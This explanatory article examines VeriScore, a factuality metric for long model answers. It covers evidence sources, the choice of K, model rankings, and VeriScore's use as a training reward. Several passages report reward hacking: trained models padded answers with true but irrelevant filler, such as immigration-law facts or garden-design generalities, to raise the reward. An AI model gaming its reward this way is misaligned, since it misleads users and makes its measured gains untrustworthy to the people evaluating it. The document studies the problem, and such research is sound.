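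In Zheng and colleagues' test of EAVer, by contrast, VeriScore accepted about half of the claims that people had labeled unsupported. The audit's figures imply that it accepted only about 7% of such claims. The two tests used different claims, and the audit tests only how well VeriScore judges claims against its evidence. If an unreliable website repeats a false claim, a verifier that accepts the claim is correct by the audit's standard. This may explain some of the gap, but the gap seems too large for it to explain all of it. VeriScore's tendency to reject too many claims may therefore not hold for every verifier model and set of claims.

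### Other evidence and repeat runs

Changing the evidence can change a score more than any of these errors does. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biography claims with the same verifier, but gave it passages from each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results. The baseline model's precision fell from 0.351 to 0.140, though its answers and the extracted claims were the same. The Wikipedia passages supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported, while the web results supported nearly all of those that Wikipedia did. The models' ranking also changed.

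The lower figure is not the more accurate one, because a single article leaves out much that is true about a person, as the example of Lanny Flaherty's biography showed for FActScore. The annotators also confirmed only 76% of the claims that the verifier accepted using Wikipedia, a much smaller share than with web evidence. But the size of the drop shows that a precision of 0.35 depends on the source of evidence as well as the model, so scores based on different sources are not comparable.

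Rajendhran and colleagues compared the Google results for each claim, which VeriScore uses, with those for each original sentence, which VeriFastScore uses. Only 17% of the links from the claim searches also appeared in the sentence searches, although about 60% of the claims had at least one link in common. Changing the search method affected scores much less than switching to Wikipedia did. VeriFastScore's scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.87 when it used claim search results and at 0.80 when it used sentence search results. Part of that difference may come from the test data, since the 0.80 figure covers only one of the two collections.

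Repeating a run can also change the result. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, VeriScore produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Two lists of 25 claims count as different if even one claim differs, so the scores may have changed little. Song and colleagues intended their open-weight models to be deterministic, so the same input would always give the same output. That would remove the variation in extraction, but Google's search results would still change over time.

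## What do VeriScore's comparisons of models show?

### The 2024 comparison

Song and colleagues used the open-weight version of VeriScore to compare 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Each model answered 50 prompts in each of six domains: biographies, ELI5, AskHistorians, ShareGPT, LongFact and FreshBooks. LongFact is the prompt set on 38 topics that accompanied SAFE. For FreshBooks, the model had to continue a passage from a recent non-fiction book. The table gives the scores of seven models, multiplied by 100.

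| Model | Average | Biographies | LongFact | ELI5 | AskHistorians | ShareGPT | FreshBooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 56.7 | 86.7 | 71.7 | 61.4 | 51.5 | 70.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61.2 | 52.7 | 83.6 | 63.4 | 49.8 | 51.6 | 66.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 58.5 | 47.6 | 78.0 | 64.9 | 51.1 | 51.4 | 58.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54.4 | 37.6 | 80.7 | 56.2 | 40.7 | 51.7 | 59.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 51.5 | 30.0 | 72.0 | 58.8 | 41.2 | 54.8 | 52.4 |
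| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 48.2 | 14.1 | 70.3 | 57.9 | 45.2 | 49.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 27.4 | 4.6 | 60.7 | 28.8 | 17.8 | 27.6 | 25.1 |

GPT-4o had the highest average of the 16 models, and Gemma 2B had the lowest. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest average of the open-weight models. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the results are now mainly useful for understanding the metric.

Song and colleagues concluded that larger models tend to score higher, but in their results Qwen1.5 with 1.8 billion parameters had a higher average score than two models with seven billion. *FactBench* (2025), a benchmark with a different factuality metric, found that Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did no better than the 70-billion version.

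Scores depend heavily on the domain. GPT-4o scored 30 points lower on biographies than on LongFact. Its precision also fell, from 85.4% to 53.5%. Precision doesn't depend on *K*, so the domains' different *K* values don't explain the gap.

The ranking of the models changes between domains too. Song and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which considers every possible pair of models and asks whether two rankings put the pair in the same order. Without ties,

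τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

so identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Sixteen models form 120 pairs. The biography ranking had a tau of 0.83 with the ranking by average score, which means that 10 pairs were in the opposite order. For ShareGPT, tau was 0.56, with 26 pairs in the opposite order. The best model on ShareGPT was the small Mistral 7B v0.2, ahead of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

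Song and colleagues inferred that a test of factuality needs several kinds of task. The ShareGPT result is weak evidence for this. Eleven of the 16 models scored between 48.6 and 54.8 on ShareGPT, and with 50 answers each, chance could explain much of the change in the models' ranking. Other differences are too large for chance to explain. Qwen1.5 scored slightly higher than Claude 3 Sonnet on ELI5 but less than half as high on biographies.

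### Longer answers

Qwen1.5 did well on ELI5 because it wrote longer answers, averaging 21 sentences to Sonnet's 14. Its precision was lower than Sonnet's (49% vs. 59%), but its recall was higher (74% vs. 56%).

Two versions of GPT-3.5 show the same effect. On LongFact, the November 2023 version had the highest precision of any model, 90.8%. But it wrote only about ten sentences per answer, so its recall was 56.3% and its score was 64.7, the fourth lowest. The June 2023 version had a lower precision, 87.7%, but wrote 17 sentences per answer and scored 77.6. Over all six domains, the average score was 43.5 for the November version and 56.0 for the June version.

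Length also mattered on FreshQA, which Song and colleagues left out of the average because its questions mostly need only short answers. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, scored 77.9 and GPT-4o only 58.2. Haiku was more precise, at 75.3% to 67.9%, but most of the gap came from recall, which was 89% for Haiku and 55% for GPT-4o. Haiku averaged 5.5 sentences per answer and GPT-4o 2.6. *K* was only four, but a correct one-sentence answer could still contain fewer claims than that.

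Song and colleagues call it debatable whether longer answers are better. The main argument for rewarding detail is that a score based on precision alone favors answers that say very little. But they acknowledge that their formula penalizes a short, direct answer whenever other models add material nobody asked for. They also cite Min and colleagues' finding that facts later in a long answer tend to be less accurate.

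Chen and colleagues, who used VeriScore as a training signal in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, want to measure detail but reject *K*, because the median number of claims that some group of models happens to produce is not a good estimate of how many a complete answer needs. They report precision and the number of supported claims separately. This seems the better practice, since a reader can then see whether a model gained by being more accurate or by writing more. (They also object that recall can exceed 1, but VeriScore caps it.)

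### The choice of *K*

*K* is a median over all the compared models, so a model's score can change when other models join the comparison. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several values of *K*. The biographies scored 0.442 at *K* = 5, a value that came from a group of 12 models, five of which gave very short answers. The score fell to 0.331 at *K* = 29, which was the median for a single model.

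The ranking was more stable than the scores. The six models in this test kept the same order on biographies at all five values of *K*. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of 253 factual requests from real users, only two nearly tied models changed places.

But these models, apart from one that barely answered, wrote answers of similar length, and *K* matters more when lengths differ. At *K* = 21, the longest of the three invented answers used earlier to illustrate the formula scores highest and the shortest scores lowest. At *K* = 6, the order would reverse, with the short answer without errors scoring 1.00, the 20-claim answer 0.86 and the 40-claim answer 0.75.

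### VeriScore as a training reward

Chen and colleagues also used VeriScore to compare reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, with similar models that answer directly. The reasoning models had lower average precision across six benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.7% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55.0%, while QwQ-32B scored 38.3% and Qwen2.5-32B scored 51.4%. GPT-4o still rated DeepSeek-R1's answers better overall than DeepSeek-V3's 55% of the time, and QwQ-32B's better than Qwen2.5-32B's 68% of the time.

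Chen and colleagues suspected that developers had trained reasoning models mainly on mathematics and code, and they tried to train one for factuality. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each prompt, a formula gives each answer a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. An answer in the wrong format received −1. For all others, the formula was

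reward = *S* / (|*C*| + 1) + λ log(1 + *S*) + μ*J*

where *S* and |*C*| are again the numbers of supported and extracted claims. The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. *J* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much the last two terms count.

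They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and first trained it on example answers that VeriScore had rated precise. They then tried several versions of the reward. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
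| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail together gave the best results on VeriScore's measures. But GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers only 37% of the time, because the model had learned to add true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Exploiting a flaw in a reward like this is called reward hacking.

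Chen and colleagues therefore chose precision and relevance for their main model. Its precision rose by 23.1 points, it made 23% more supported claims, and it did slightly better than the untrained model in GPT-4o's judgement. The number of claims rose even without the detail term, probably in part because of the "+ 1" in the first term. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.5 on that term, while an answer with 20 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.95.

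These are large gains, but VeriScore both supplied the reward and measured the result, and nobody checked the answers by hand.

Two other teams have used VeriScore as a reward, with different results. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen3-8B. The share of incorrect claims, measured with a method similar to FActScore, fell from 61.9% to 40.6%. But the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges the general quality of answers, also fell, from 54.7 to 42.2. They found that the model had added irrelevant facts and replaced informative details with trivially true statements.

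Their own alternative gives an answer a score of 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the whole answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. It reduced the share of incorrect claims further, to 37.5%, and left the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged at 53.9. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a VeriScore reward as a baseline for their own method and found no such gain in accuracy. Qwen3-8B's precision went from 60.2% to 60.3%. Llama-3.1-8B's VeriScore rose from 61.5 to 68.0, but almost all of the gain came from recall, which rose from 67.7% to 80.6%, while precision stayed at about 63%. The teams evaluated their models differently, and it is unclear why their results for Qwen3-8B disagree so much.

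### Five training methods on one model

Amatya and colleagues compared five published methods for making models more factual. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each one:

- FLAME has the model learn from pairs of its own answers, preferring the one with higher precision.
- FactAlign, the method by Huang and Chen, labels both whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable.
- KnowRL rewards correct short answers, and gives a smaller reward for admitting ignorance.
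- FactGRPO is Amatya and colleagues' name for the VeriScore-based method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer and adds this estimate to the prompt.

They scored the results with VeriScore, fixing *K* at 20 for biographies and 19 for Alpaca-Fact. They also calculated scores after a language model had removed filler, meaning claims that were supported but irrelevant. The table shows the results for 490 biographies.

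| Method | Claims per answer | Precision | Precision without filler | F1@20 without filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

Only two of the gains on the long-answer tests were statistically significant. One was FAITH's gain in precision without filler, but FAITH had learned to answer in a few words, so its biographies contained less than one claim on average. The other was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in F1@20 without filler, which was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues raised *K* from 20 to 23.

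FAITH's precision also depended heavily on how answers without any claims were treated. On Alpaca-Fact, it was 0.101 if those answers counted as zero and 0.781 if they were left out.

The comparison does not refute the published gains of FactGRPO, because Amatya and colleagues ran only 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They also trained each method only once. Their result shows that this shorter training is not enough, but the full training might still work.

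#### Filler and repeated claims

For every method except FAITH, 36% to 46% of biographies contained filler. Removing it lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. These figures are upper bounds because the human audit found that the language model had also removed many relevant claims.

Amatya and colleagues describe FactGRPO as open to reward hacking, because its reward rose with the number of filler claims. In one case, the model wrote that it had no information about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. A relevant biography with 12 of 28 claims supported, close to the untrained model's average, would score 0.41 on that term, plus at most 0.1 for relevance. The Suarez answer came from an earlier run without the relevance term, but that term is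 too small to have changed which answer scored higher.

Still, the reward did not clearly make filler more common. On biographies, 36% of FactGRPO's answers contained filler, the lowest share of any method that gave long answers. But on Alpaca-Fact, removing filler lowered its precision by 15 points, the largest drop of any method.

VeriScore can also count the same fact more than once, as it did when two claims differed only in using "a" or "an". While recall is below 1, each supported repetition raises the score. This may matter most for weak models. When Amatya and colleagues separately tested FactAlign on a two-billion-parameter model, a third of the model's answers before training repeated a sentence at least three times.

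### Current use

Researchers now use VeriScore mainly to test new methods on fairly small open-weight models. *Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, uses it both to evaluate models and to prepare training data. Luo and colleagues used VeriScore to rate each step of a model's reasoning, and trained the model to label its own steps as reliable or unreliable and to base its answer on the reliable ones. This training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 61.5 to 71.8 and its precision from 62.9% to 70.4%. Where the model knew little, access to outside documents helped much more than the training did. The documents raised Qwen3-8B's biography score from 39.9 to 84.4, while the training alone raised it to 49.7.

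In that study, GPT-5 extracted and verified the claims, and *K* was the median number of supported claims, not extracted claims. Qwen3-8B's average of 65.6 therefore can't be compared with the 66.5 that GPT-4o received in 2024. The same model can also get quite different results in different studies. Biographies written by the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a precision of 25.9% in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* and 35.1% in the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, who used a larger set of people.

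Some researchers pair VeriScore with a second measure to catch statements that are true but irrelevant. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* uses VeriScore as its main metric but also has a language model judge which answers are more helpful. Others compare their own methods with VeriScore. Wang and colleagues did this for a new metric in August 2026, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* proposes a reward that needs no searches and takes about a quarter as long as VeriScore to compute when everything runs in sequence.

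There appear to be no published VeriScore results for the leading models of 2026. This year's studies do use GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but to extract and verify other models' claims.
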